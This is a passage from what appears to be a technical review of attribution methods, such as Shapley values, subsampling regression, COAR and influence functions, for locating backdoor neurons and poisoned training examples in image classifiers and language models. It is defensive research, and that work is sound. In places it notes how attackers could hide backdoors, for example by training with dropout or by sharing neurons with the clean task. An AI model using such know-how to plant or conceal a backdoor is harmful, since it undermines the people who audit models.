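with probability at least 1 − δ, if a filter's marginal contributions span a range of at most 1. For δ = 0.05, the second term alone takes about 86,000 samples to fall to 0.0001, the tolerance they used. Estimating every filter that precisely would be very slow.

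They measured the saving on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, which they had trained to classify the gender of faces. Plain Monte Carlo sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit version needed 8.7% as many on average, and most of those samples went to filters close to the cut-off for the top 100. Its values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from plain sampling, which suggests that the Bernstein bound is quite pessimistic. Truncation reduced the computation by roughly another factor of ten. For Inception-v3, the calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

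*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same sampling rule. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) treats finding the top k items as a separate problem. In one test with ten items, its top-k sampler needed 2,976 evaluations on average to find the best five, compared with 7,793 for the basic version. Ten items have only 1,024 subsets, fewer than either average, so the test compares the samplers but does not yet show a practical saving. Other researchers have developed faster samplers specifically for pruning backdoored networks.

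### Removing the filters that score highest

Removing the 10 highest-ranked filters from Inception-v3 lowered its test accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy, so the ranking identifies filters the network depends on. Neuron conductance, a gradient-based method that took about as much computation, required twice as many removals to reduce accuracy to chance.

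Ghorbani and Zou compared the method with leave-one-out on single classes, defining V as the share of a class's images that the network recognised. Across four classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values reduced recognition more than removing those that leave-one-out ranked highest. For carousels, removing the top 20 filters by Shapley value left recognition at 8%, compared with 40% for the top 20 by conductance. Each class had only 25 test images, so 8% corresponds to two images.

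Another experiment is closer to searching for a backdoor. An adversarial attack changes an image's pixels slightly so that a normally trained network misclassifies it. Ghorbani and Zou set V to the attack's success rate minus accuracy on clean images, and removed the 16 filters with the highest values. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. These values had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with those for ordinary accuracy, so a ranking based on clean accuracy would have been a poor guide to the attack. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters were removed can design new perturbations. Someone who planted a backdoor before selling the model can't change it afterwards. However, Ghorbani and Zou could generate unlimited attacked images, while a defender looking for a backdoor may not have any images that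 contain the trigger.

Training affects how strongly Shapley values concentrate in a few filters. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random filters during training and tends to make them duplicate one another. Its Shapley values were closer to 0, and removing its highest-ranked filters did less damage than in the first network, although removing 30 still destroyed its performance. An attacker might therefore make trigger neurons harder to find by training a backdoored network with dropout.

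### Larger models and whole outputs

Multiperturbation Shapley analysis also ablates combinations of components in random orders. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applied it to every neuron and connection in a small network. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) later extended it to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight experts each (blocks of neurons that the model uses selectively for different words). They sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts, which took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor, or about three seconds per ablation if they reused no results.

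One expert in the first layer mattered for every task they tried. Removing it cut average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. They also ranked the experts by contribution to arithmetic and tested the ranking on school maths problems, where the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, while removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The model is far larger than Inception-v3, but there are far fewer components to analyze, each with many millions of parameters, so most of the search would remain after identifying an expert that contributes to a backdoor.

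Other work on language models also reduces the number of components or combinations. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) scores whole layers and removes at most four at a time. By its formula, a 32-layer model would need 120 evaluations. The paper acknowledges that this limit overestimates the values but claims that their order stays accurate.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores the 704 attention heads of TinyLlama, a small language model, using only pairwise interactions. This kind of approximation can fail for a redundant backdoor. If any one of three neurons is enough for the backdoor to work, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, but expanding V from the empty network and stopping at pairs gives each a score of 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

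The more useful change for backdoor research may be to calculate a separate Shapley value for each element of the output, such as each pixel of an image. An ordinary Shapley value is a single number, so it doesn't show which part of the output a component affects. Dixit and colleagues let V(S) be the entire output, so the result, which they call a Shapley Mode, has the same shape as the output. They computed one for each of the 1,987 filters in a network that generates faces, and grouped the filters by the pixels they affected. Removing one group made a smiling face close its lips over its teeth.

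In a classifier, V could be the list of scores for all classes on a set of triggered images. Components that push many different images towards one class would then be suspect, even if the investigator didn't know the target class in advance. Dixit and colleagues have not tried this, and it would still require triggered images.

They also caution that the values of individual neurons can't show whether two neurons duplicate each other, and propose analysing pairs. Mixtral's 256 experts form 32,640 pairs, while Inception-v3's filters form about 148 million.

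## Subsampling estimators

To estimate Shapley values by removing items in random order, an investigator needs a separate evaluation for every item in every order. A subsampling estimator removes random groups of items instead, so a single evaluation carries information about all of them. The steps are the same for training examples and neurons:

1. Draw a random subset S, for instance by keeping each item independently with probability q.
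2. Measure V(S) by retraining or ablation.
3. Repeat this m times.
4. For each item, compare the runs that kept it with the runs that didn't, or fit a model that predicts V(S) from the items in S.

This matters most for training data. Detecting the small effect in the earlier example took 20,000 runs with the training example and 20,000 without it. Testing each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images this way would take about a billion runs. If each run instead trains on a random half of the data, 40,000 runs provide a comparison for every image, because each image is included in about half of them. The comparison is noisier because the rest of the training set also changes between runs.

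### Comparing averages

The simplest version of step 4 is the difference in means:

D(i) = (mean of V(S) over runs with i) − (mean of V(S) over runs without i).

Feldman and Zhang estimated the influence of training examples this way in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). When each item is included independently of the others, the other items have the same distribution whether or not item i is included. D(i) therefore estimates item i's average marginal contribution, V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S), over random subsets S of the other items.

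In the four-neuron network, where either t or u can carry the trigger signal, V_trig is always 1 when t is on. When t is off, V_trig is 1 only if u is on, which happens with probability q. The expected difference, which is t's score, is therefore 1 − q. If the backdoor needed both neurons, t would matter only when u was on, and its score would be q.

| Choice of q | Score of t, either is enough | Score of t, both needed |
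|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (Banzhaf value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| approaching 1 (leave-one-out) | 0 | 1 |
| uniform between 0 and 1 (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out is the limit in which almost none of the other items are removed. At q = 0.5, every subset of the other items is equally likely, so the expected score is an equal-weight average over subsets. This average is the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf used in 1965 to measure voting power, and it has all the Shapley properties except efficiency.

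Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* that drawing a new q for each run, uniformly between 0 and 1, gives the Shapley value. For a fixed q, the number of other items in S follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over q makes every size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, with probability 1/n, which is the weight the Shapley formula gives to each size.

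The Banzhaf value gives every subset equal weight, and almost all subsets of a large set contain close to half of its items. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, and more than 99% of their subsets have between 8,400 and 8,820 members. Removing a random 10% of them already destroys the network's performance, so the filters' Banzhaf values would mostly measure differences between broken networks.

### Training sets of different sizes

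Lin and colleagues ran into the same problem. They poisoned CIFAR-10, trained models on random subsets of it, and defined V as the probability a model gave the attacker's label on a triggered image. Removing up to half of the data at random had no effect on V. V rose from 0 to 1 between 10% and 50% of the full training set size, so no single example would have had much influence at q = 0.9.

The useful range of the sampling rate q can be narrow. In a simplified case, suppose an attacker plants 50 poisoned examples and the backdoor forms once training includes at least 10 of them. Adding one poisoned example then changes whether the backdoor forms only in runs that include exactly 9 of the other 49. The probability of this is about 14% at q = 0.2, 0.07% at q = 0.4 and 0.0004% at q = 0.5.

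An investigator rarely knows the threshold in advance, so Lin and colleagues vary q. They define the average marginal effect (AME) as an item's average marginal contribution over a chosen distribution of q, and in most experiments they draw q from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With this grid, each of the 50 poisoned examples has an AME of about 0.035, compared with a Shapley value of 1/50, or 0.02. The grid does much worse if any one of the 50 examples is enough to create the backdoor. The AME is then about 0.000004, while the Shapley value is still 0.02 because it includes very small training sets that the grid leaves out.

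Varying q also makes the presence of one example predict the presence of the others, because a run with q = 0.8 includes most of them. A regression on ordinary 0/1 indicators can therefore confuse their effects. Lin and colleagues instead code an example as 1/q when it is present and −1/(1 − q) when it is absent, up to a constant factor. These codes average to zero at every q (at q = 0.2 they are 5 and −1.25, and 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 0), so one example's code is uncorrelated with the others. With enough runs, its regression coefficient equals the AME times a known constant.

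### Why sparsity saves runs

Ordinary linear regression needs at least as many runs as it has coefficients to estimate, or 50,000 training runs for CIFAR-10. LASSO, a form of regression that favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients, can manage with fewer. It minimises

Σⱼ (V(Sⱼ) − prediction for Sⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|,

where wᵢ is the coefficient of item i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. If only k of the n items have any effect, the required number of runs grows in proportion to k log n rather than n. Pooled blood tests save effort for a similar reason: when few samples are positive, testing mixtures takes fewer tests than checking every sample.

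In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Lin and colleagues planted 50 poisoned images among 50,000, so k log₂ n is about 780. They trained 16 times that many models, roughly 12,500, whereas leave-one-out would need at least 50,000. The same models can be used for any number of test inputs, since only V changes. For their largest experiments, they fine-tuned the full model on each subset instead of training from scratch. This takes less computation, but the full model has already seen the examples that each subset excludes.

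Lin and colleagues call sparsity a strong assumption, although their results also hold if the effects are only approximately sparse. The assumption seems reasonable when searching for a few dozen poisoned images, but it is less helpful against heavy poisoning. If an attacker alters 10% of CIFAR-10, k is 5,000 and k log₂ n is about 78,000, so the bound does not guarantee any reduction in training runs compared with ordinary regression.

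LASSO can also give nonzero coefficients to examples that had no effect. To control these errors, Lin and colleagues add a dummy variable, called a knockoff, for each example. They draw its value using the same q as for the real example, but it never affects training, so any nonzero coefficient it receives is due to chance. The knockoffs' coefficients help set the threshold above which a real example's coefficient counts as evidence of an effect.

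### From datamodels to COAR

A datamodel is a linear function that predicts a trained model's output on one test input from which examples were in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022 and fitted them with LASSO, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). A datamodel's coefficients serve as influence scores, and an investigator can test its predictions by training models on new subsets of the data and comparing the results. Fitting a datamodel requires many training runs. According to Zhang and colleagues, a later method called TRAK reduces this computation by estimating datamodels in a transformed space where the learning problem is convex.

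COAR, short for component attribution via regression, applies the same idea to the parts of a trained network. For one input, Shah and colleagues do the following:

1. Choose a random set containing a fixed fraction α of the components, and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the input through the ablated network and record the correct-class margin, their usual score (the correct class minus the strongest wrong one).
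3. Repeat this m times with new random sets.
4. Find the intercept b and weights wᵢ that minimise the squared error of the prediction V(S) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, where the sum runs over the components in S, the ones left intact.

The weight wᵢ is the estimated influence of component i. When there are thousands of components, ablating a fixed fraction α of them gives nearly the same results as keeping each one with probability q = 1 − α.

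The margin is positive when the network classifies the input correctly and negative when it doesn't. Unlike accuracy on a single image, it can register damage too small to change the predicted class. On a triggered image that the network misclassifies, components that support the backdoor should have negative weights. Shah and colleagues used such weights to choose the 25 filters they ablated in their blue-square experiment.

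| Network | Components | Ablated in each run | Ablated networks, m | Runs per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |

COAR therefore took between 2.4 and 22 times as many evaluations as leave-one-out in these setups.

### Predicting unseen ablations

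To see whether the extra evaluations were worthwhile, Shah and colleagues ablated new random sets of components and compared the resulting margins with COAR's predictions. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, with 5% of the filters ablated, the average correlation was 0.65. Adding up leave-one-out effects gave 0.34, the best result among four alternatives to COAR. Squaring these correlations suggests that COAR explained about 42% of the variation in a typical image's margin, compared with about 12% for leave-one-out.

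The correlation was 0.74 on the CIFAR-10 network with 10% of the filters ablated. It fell to 0.70 when Shah and colleagues ablated 12.5% and to 0.68 at 15%, still using weights fitted at 10%. They also found that COAR could beat leave-one-out on ImageNet with 20,000 ablated networks, which is a fifth of the original sample and slightly fewer than leave-one-out requires.

Early results on language models varied. For GPT-2, Shah and colleagues treated 64,512 weight vectors as components and ablated 2.5% of them at a time. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.85 with the true margins on short stories. For Phi-2, they used blocks of ten weight vectors as components, and the correlation was 0.66 on yes-or-no reading questions.

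These tests are good evidence that the weights predict the effects of random ablations. They are weaker evidence about any particular filter, because the weights of a few backdoor filters among 22,720 could be quite wrong without lowering the overall correlation much.

### The ablation fraction

The ablation fraction affects which backdoors the regression can detect. Suppose either t or u alone is enough for the backdoor to work. If COAR ablates 10% of the components at a time, it ablates both in 1% of runs, or about 500 of 50,000, which is probably enough to detect them. With five interchangeable neurons, it ablates all five in only one run in 100,000, so 50,000 runs would probably include no such case and V_trig would never change. At 50% ablation, about 3% of runs would ablate all five. Measuring the margin may help in a real network, since ablating one of the five could lower the score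 of the attacker's class even if the prediction stays the same.

Ablating half of the network brings back the problem of broken networks. Shah and colleagues chose the ablation fraction α by checking how much accuracy survived random ablation and how closely the ablated network's outputs tracked the original ones. Removing 1% of the filters had little effect on the CIFAR-10 network, while removing 15% sharply reduced the accuracy of both ResNets. The vision transformer withstood 15% much better, so a fraction that suits one architecture may not suit another.

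COAR can also use a gentler ablation that halves a component's activations. On the CIFAR-10 network, COAR's correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablation fractions between 1% and 40%, and the resulting weights also predicted the effect of setting components to zero. The gentler ablation would let an investigator disturb many more components at once. However, halving the output of a neuron that responds very strongly to a trigger might not stop the neuron from activating the backdoor.

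On the ResNet-50, weights fitted at a 5% ablation fraction predicted the effects of small ablations better, while weights fitted at 10% were better for large ones. Shah and colleagues treat this as a question of predictive accuracy, but how a component's weight changes with the fraction could also be informative. In the toy network, t's weight rises with the ablation fraction if u can replace it, and falls if the backdoor needs both neurons. Fitting COAR at two fractions might therefore help distinguish backup neurons from neurons that work together.

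Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a much higher fraction in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They studied how ten models with 1 to 13 billion parameters name the main object in a picture. Ablating heads one at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, in 80% of cases no single head accounted for more than 5% of the score. They then ablated a random 75% of the heads in each of 10,000 runs per image and fitted a linear model to predict the score. The average correlation between predicted and true scores was above 0.88 for all ten models.

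The models probably withstood the ablation because it was narrow. Kim and colleagues replaced only the image information available to each head with an average over 100 other images, and left its access to the text unchanged. The same restriction might be useful when a trigger occupies a known part of the input.

Kim and colleagues' follow-up tests also point to redundancy. In the first, they started with every head ablated and restored the highest-ranked heads until the score reached 80% of its original value. In the second, they started with the intact model and ablated the highest-ranked heads until the score fell below 20%. The second test required many more heads, and the gap grew with model size. A small group of heads was enough to restore most of the score, but the other heads could still produce much of it after that group was ablated. If backdoors in large models behave similarly,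 ablating a few heads that can produce the attacker's output may not disable the backdoor.

### Adding interactions

A linear model gives each component a single weight, so it has to average over cases in which the component matters and cases in which it doesn't. This is why the weights of t and u depend on q. Let t and u be 1 for on and 0 for off, as before. If either is enough,

V_trig = t + u − tu,

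and if both are needed, V_trig = tu. A regression that includes the product tu recovers these formulas at any q strictly between 0 and 1, given enough runs. The coefficient of the product is −1 for the redundant pair and +1 for the pair that works together, so it separates two cases that Shapley and Banzhaf values don't.

The difficulty is the number of products, since the 2,306 filters of the CIFAR-10 network form about 2.7 million pairs, before counting larger groups. ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues' method, searches for the few interactions that matter. It evaluates random subsets at q = 0.5 and fits gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. It then converts the trees into a sum of interaction terms and keeps the largest terms. In two tests on input features, about 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full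 set.

Butler and colleagues applied this to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, working on three layers at a time. V was accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. They used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep. On separate questions, the networks pruned with ProxySPEX were consistently more accurate than those pruned with LASSO or the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions within a layer accounted for more of the fitted model in the later layers, so ranking heads individually may be least reliable there.

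They also looked for interactions between CIFAR-10 training images. Very similar images tended to be redundant, with a joint influence smaller than the sum of their separate influences. Some images from different classes had a joint influence larger than the sum, apparently because together they shaped the boundary between the classes. Poisoned examples with the same trigger might show either pattern, depending on whether the training set already contains enough of them to teach the backdoor.

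Applying ProxySPEX to every filter of an image classifier would involve many more features than Butler and colleagues' main comparisons, where inputs had at most 512. Those comparisons used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n evaluations for n features. By the same rule, 2,306 filters would take roughly 52,000 to 206,000 ablated networks, or one to four times COAR's sample.

The search also relies on subsets of a large interaction having large effects themselves. In the redundant pair, t and u have individual effects as well as a joint one, so the trees can find one neuron and then the other. In the earlier pair, which helps only when both neurons are on or both are off, neither neuron has an average effect of its own at q = 0.5, so the trees have no individual effect to find first. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that their method does worse on interactions of this kind.

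## Why clean inputs hide the components of a backdoor

Defenders who don't know the trigger have only a trained network and some clean inputs, so the easiest scores to compute are clean accuracy and clean loss. Removing a component that does nothing on clean inputs changes neither score, so its leave-one-out influence on both is zero, even if the backdoor can't work without it.

Gu and colleagues found neurons in their road-sign network that responded only to the trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found the same pattern in a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses and a speech recogniser whose trigger was a noise pattern. A component is silent if its output is zero or another constant on every clean input in the test.

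### A neuron that outputs zero

Many image classifiers use ReLU neurons, whose output is

a = max(0, w·x + b),

where x is the list of outputs from the previous layer, w holds the incoming weights and b is the bias. Suppose w·x + b is negative on every clean input, so that a is always 0. Each of the basic influence estimates is then 0 as well.

| Estimate on clean inputs | Formula | Why it is 0 |
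|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | V(N) − V(N∖{i}) | ablation replaces 0 with 0 |
| Gradient times activation | a · ∂V/∂a | a is 0 |
| Gradient for an outgoing weight | a · ∂V/∂y, where y is the next neuron's input sum | a is 0 |
| Gradient for an incoming weight | ∂V/∂a · (slope of the ReLU) · xⱼ | the ReLU is flat below zero |

These zeros are exact, and more clean inputs won't change them unless one of the new inputs activates the neuron. Multiplying the weights by their gradients doesn't help either. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) uses that product to approximate how much removing a filter changes the clean loss, but the product is 0 for a ReLU filter that no clean input activates.

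The gradient ∂V/∂a on its own can be nonzero. It measures how the score would change if the neuron's output rose slightly, and a backdoor neuron may well have strong outgoing weights.

The result also depends on the ablation method. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, set a pruned neuron's incoming weights to zero but keep its bias b, so it outputs max(0, b). If w·x is −3 and b is 1, the neuron outputs 0 before this ablation and 1 after it, so the clean score may change. Similarly, a neuron that outputs 5 on every clean input has no influence under mean ablation with clean reference inputs, but setting its output to zero may affect the score through spoofing. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU. A neuron with the common GELU function and an input sum of −2 outputs about −0.05, so its clean influence would probably be small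 but not exactly zero.

### Ablating other neurons too

Shapley values and subsampling scores also depend on networks in which other components are ablated. A neuron that is silent in the intact network therefore isn't necessarily a null item, because ablating earlier neurons changes its input x and may push w·x + b above zero. But a first-layer filter that is silent in the intact network stays silent whichever other components are ablated, because its inputs are the pixels.

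Suppose a backdoor neuron t in a later layer receives input from two ordinary neurons, f and g. On clean images, f outputs 2 with a weight of +1, g outputs 3 with a weight of −1, and the bias is −0.5. The sum is 2 − 3 − 0.5 = −1.5, so t is inactive. Ablating g raises the sum to 1.5, so t activates. Suppose also that activating t sends every clean image to the attacker's class, so that clean accuracy falls from 1 to 0, and that ablating f or g does no other damage.

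Neuron t then lowers clean accuracy whenever f is on and g is off. In a random order, f comes before t and t before g one time in six, so t has a Shapley value of −1/6. If each neuron has a 10% chance of ablation, as in COAR's test on the CIFAR-10 network, f is on and g is off in 9% of runs, and t's subsampling score is −0.09. Its leave-one-out score is still 0.

The negative scores are correct, but they measure t's effect in damaged networks. An ordinary silent neuron with similar inputs could push the output towards some other class and harm clean accuracy just as much. Such nonzero scores are therefore noise in a search for backdoors.

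Subsampling also adds sampling error. With 50,000 runs and 10% ablation, the difference in means for a neuron that never affects V has a standard deviation of about 1.5% of V's standard deviation across runs. A ranking from clean inputs would therefore order the silent neurons randomly.

### Backdoor neurons and dead neurons

In the four-neuron network, t and u do nothing on clean inputs, no matter which neurons the investigator ablates, so every estimator gives the same answer on the clean score.

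| Neuron | LOO on V_clean | Shapley on V_clean | Subsampling on V_clean | Shapley on V_trig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

V_clean would take the same values if t and u didn't exist, so no way of combining them can distinguish t and u from d. In a real network, the counterpart of d is a dead neuron, which outputs zero on both triggered and clean inputs.

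A network can have many dead neurons. Liu and colleagues removed filters from the last convolutional layer in order of their average activation on clean inputs, lowest first. Removing the first filters affected neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate, because neither clean inputs nor inputs with the trigger activated them. After they had removed between 68% and 82% of the filters, depending on the network, the attack success rate dropped sharply while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. Clean accuracy fell only later, as they removed more filters. A defender without the trigger can't tell when the attack success rate has dropped.

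Removing every silent neuron doesn't affect the clean inputs in the test, but it can affect other clean inputs, because some neurons are silent only because the test is small. A neuron that responds to one clean image in 1,000 has a 61% chance of staying silent on 500 random clean images, the number that Wu and Wang assume a defender has for CIFAR-10. A neuron that responds to an unusual kind of road sign could therefore have the same score as a backdoor neuron.

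### Poisoned examples and clean loss

Clean scores are similarly poor at revealing poisoned training examples. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) backdoored several classifiers of handwritten digits. At every poisoning rate, clean accuracy stayed within 1.15 points of the original, while the attack success rate was extremely high. On pictures of clothing, the largest loss was 3.3 points, for a linear classifier with 20% poisoned data, and its attack success rate was above 99%. If 1,000 poisoned examples lower clean accuracy by 1.15 points, the average effect is about 0.001 points per example, which ordinary variation between training runs would easily hide.

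The influence function shows when the estimated effect on clean loss is exactly zero. Divide the weights into a group C, which clean inputs use, and a group B, which they don't. B includes the incoming and outgoing weights of silent neurons. The gradient of the loss on a clean test input, g_clean, is then zero for every weight in B. Suppose that the gradient for a poisoned example, g_poison, is zero for every weight in C. The estimate from the earlier derivation is

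(1/n) g_cleanᵀ H⁻¹ g_poison.

If the investigator replaces the Hessian H with the identity matrix, this is the dot product of two vectors with no nonzero entries in common, so it is 0. With the full Hessian, the result is guaranteed to be 0 only if H (damped if it has no inverse) contains no terms that couple B with C. That is a strong assumption, because H comes from the whole training set, including the poisoned examples. A stop sign with a yellow square activates both the ordinary sign neurons and the backdoor neurons, so the two groups of weights probably interact.

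For one weight from each group, each with a curvature of 1 and with a coupling of ρ between them, the entry of H⁻¹ that links them is −ρ/(1 − ρ²). If the gradients have size 1, the poisoned example's influence (before dividing by n) is −0.10 when ρ is 0.1 and −0.67 when ρ is 0.5. A training example whose gradient lay entirely in C would have an influence of 1.01 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. The poisoned example's influence on clean loss is therefore small but not zero when the coupling is weak. K-FAC leaves out any coupling between weights in different layers.

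The claim that the poisoned example's gradient lies entirely in B is also a simplification. Before the network learns the backdoor, a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is just a mislabelled stop sign, and training on it shifts the weights that clean stop signs use. The influence function takes its gradients at the end of training, so it can miss these early effects. Data Shapley also evaluates the poisoned example in very small training sets, where it probably acts like any other mislabelled example. Its Shapley value for clean accuracy might therefore be negative even if removing it from the full training set doesn't change that accuracy.

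In an experiment that fits this account, *LAVA* (2023) added a square trigger to 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, relabelled them "airplane", and used 10,000 clean validation images to rank the training data. TracIn-Clean, which adds up the change in validation loss each time training uses an example, found the poisoned images much more effectively than influence functions or KNN-Shapley, which computes Shapley values for a simple nearest-neighbour classifier instead of the network. Clean data can therefore help find poisoned examples if the investigator can follow the training run.

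Influence functions may have done poorly for another reason, though, since their estimates are often unreliable in deep networks. *LAVA* left permutation-based Shapley methods, including Data Shapley, out of this test because they would have taken too much computation.

### Filters that serve both tasks

The argument so far assumes that clean inputs leave the backdoor's components inactive. Li and colleagues checked this by setting one filter at a time to zero in backdoored image classifiers. For each filter, they measured the change in loss on clean inputs with their true labels and on triggered inputs with the attacker's labels. Both are leave-one-out measurements with the sign reversed, because removing a useful filter raises the loss. They used the two changes to divide the filters into four types.

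| | Removal raises clean loss | Removal hardly changes clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Removal raises backdoor loss | hybrid | backdoor |
| Removal hardly changes backdoor loss | clean | redundant |

In plots of filters from shallow and deep layers under six attacks, removing some filters raised both the clean loss and the backdoor loss. These hybrid filters appear in a ranking by clean influence, but their rank reflects only their effect on clean inputs. If removing a filter lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and attack success by 60, it gets the same clean score as an ordinary filter whose removal lowers clean accuracy by 2 points. A defender who protected all the filters with high clean influence would therefore keep part of the backdoor.

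A hybrid filter may still contain silent weights. If one of its inputs comes from a trigger detector that outputs 0 on clean images, the weight on that input is multiplied by 0, so its gradient on those images is zero even while the filter is active. Li and colleagues similarly assume that the clean and backdoor parameters inside a hybrid filter are separate. If so, dividing the network more finely would uncover more silent components, but there would also be many more components to search.

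The overlap between the clean and backdoor tasks seems to vary with the attack and the model. Liu and colleagues removed filters with low activation on clean inputs until clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, but only from 98% to 35% for road signs. In the road-sign network, the remaining backdoor signal must have passed through filters that were more active on clean inputs.

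*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a more extreme case in spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. The attack left the labels correct. Pruning removed the neurons that fired least on clean inputs, with clean accuracy allowed to fall by up to 4 points. Attack success did not change in several tests and fell by at most 0.28 in the others, though the largest drops were highly uncertain. The paper attributes this to the network learning the trigger with neurons it already used for clean inputs. The pruning result supports this explanation, although it covers only one layer.

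Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, offer indirect evidence from ordinary image classifiers. They further trained backdoored networks to do badly on clean inputs and, in a separate run, on triggered ones. The neurons whose weights changed most in one run also tended to change most in the other. If a ReLU neuron were inactive on all clean inputs throughout the clean run, its weights would have no gradient, so the training loss would not change them. Many of the neurons involved in the backdoor were therefore probably active on clean inputs, at least after the further training had altered earlier layers.

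Recent evidence from language models suggests more separation between the components that support ordinary behaviour and those that support the backdoor. *SafeSeek* (2026) found minimal overlap between the two in backdoored models, across three types of backdoor. However, a backdoor component can still be active on clean inputs even if the clean task does not need it.

Li and colleagues warn that backdoor neurons are harder to distinguish from clean ones when attackers poison 1% of the data or less. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls training can also deliberately make the backdoor share neurons with the clean task.

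A direct test of the estimators would compute leave-one-out, Shapley and subsampling scores on clean accuracy, then compare the rankings with the known backdoor neurons. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that does this. Li and colleagues come closest with their plots of clean loss against backdoor loss, but they don't report how much the two rankings overlap. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports overlap with the neurons whose activations change most when the trigger is present, but it compares complete defences rather than these influence scores.

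In *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021) computed Shapley values for accuracy on images they had reconstructed from the network. They combined these with Shapley values for attack success, which required reconstructing the trigger first. In this version of their method, they ablated neurons with high attack values and low accuracy values. A low accuracy value was useful here because the attack value had already separated backdoor neurons from dead ones. They left for future work the problem of finding backdoor neurons with Shapley values from clean data alone. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) also uses triggered inputs, and compares the backdoored network with a clean one.

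### Switching a silent neuron on

Although setting a silent neuron to zero changes nothing, setting it to another value may expose it. Suppose a classifier gives a clean stop sign a score of 6 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", and each unit of neuron t's output adds 1 to the speed-limit score. Fixing t's output at 8 raises that score to 9, so the classifier chooses "speed limit", the attacker's label, even though the image contains no trigger. A dead neuron whose outgoing weights are zero has no effect at any value.

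The investigator has to run the network with the new value, because saturation can make the gradient misleading here too. If "stop" and "speed limit" are the only classes, the cross-entropy loss on this picture rises by about 3.04 when t goes from 0 to 8. Multiplying the gradient at 0 by 8 gives an estimated rise of only 0.05.

It isn't obvious what value to fix a neuron at. A very large value can make even an ordinary neuron disrupt the network, and fixing a frog detector at a high value might make the network classify every image as a frog. But a frog detector should at least respond to clean pictures of frogs. A neuron is more suspicious if it is inactive on all clean inputs but pushes many different images towards one class when fixed at a high value. Like denoising, this test won't expose neurons that only work together.

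Wu and Wang multiply each neuron's incoming weights and bias by factors between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and search for the factors that most increase the loss on clean inputs, so they don't have to choose an output value. Suppose the weighted inputs to an inactive neuron add up to 3 and its bias is −5, for a total of −2. Scaling the weights up and the bias down by the full amount gives 3(1 + ε) − 5(1 − ε) = −2 + 8ε, so the neuron activates once ε exceeds 0.25. If the two terms were −3 and −2, no ε below 1 could make the total positive, and activating the neuron would require changes in earlier layers.

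They tried this on three ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, one clean and two with backdoors. At the same ε, the backdoored networks made more errors on clean images than the clean network did. Most of those errors went to the attacker's class, while the clean network's errors went to other classes. This is good evidence that perturbing neurons can activate a backdoor without its trigger, but weaker evidence about any one neuron, because the search changed all of them together. Li and colleagues argue that the search can also miss backdoor filters, because strengthening a few of them is enough to raise the clean loss.

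## Tracing a backdoor to its poisoned training examples

A defender who has caught a backdoor in action has more to go on than clean inputs. If the defender also has the training data, a single triggered input, such as the photograph of the stop sign with the Post-it note, can serve as the query in a search for the poisoned examples:

1. Define V on the query, for instance as the score the model gives to the attacker's output.
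2. Estimate every training example's influence on V, and rank the examples.
3. Remove the top of the ranking and train again.
4. Measure the new model's attack success rate and clean accuracy.

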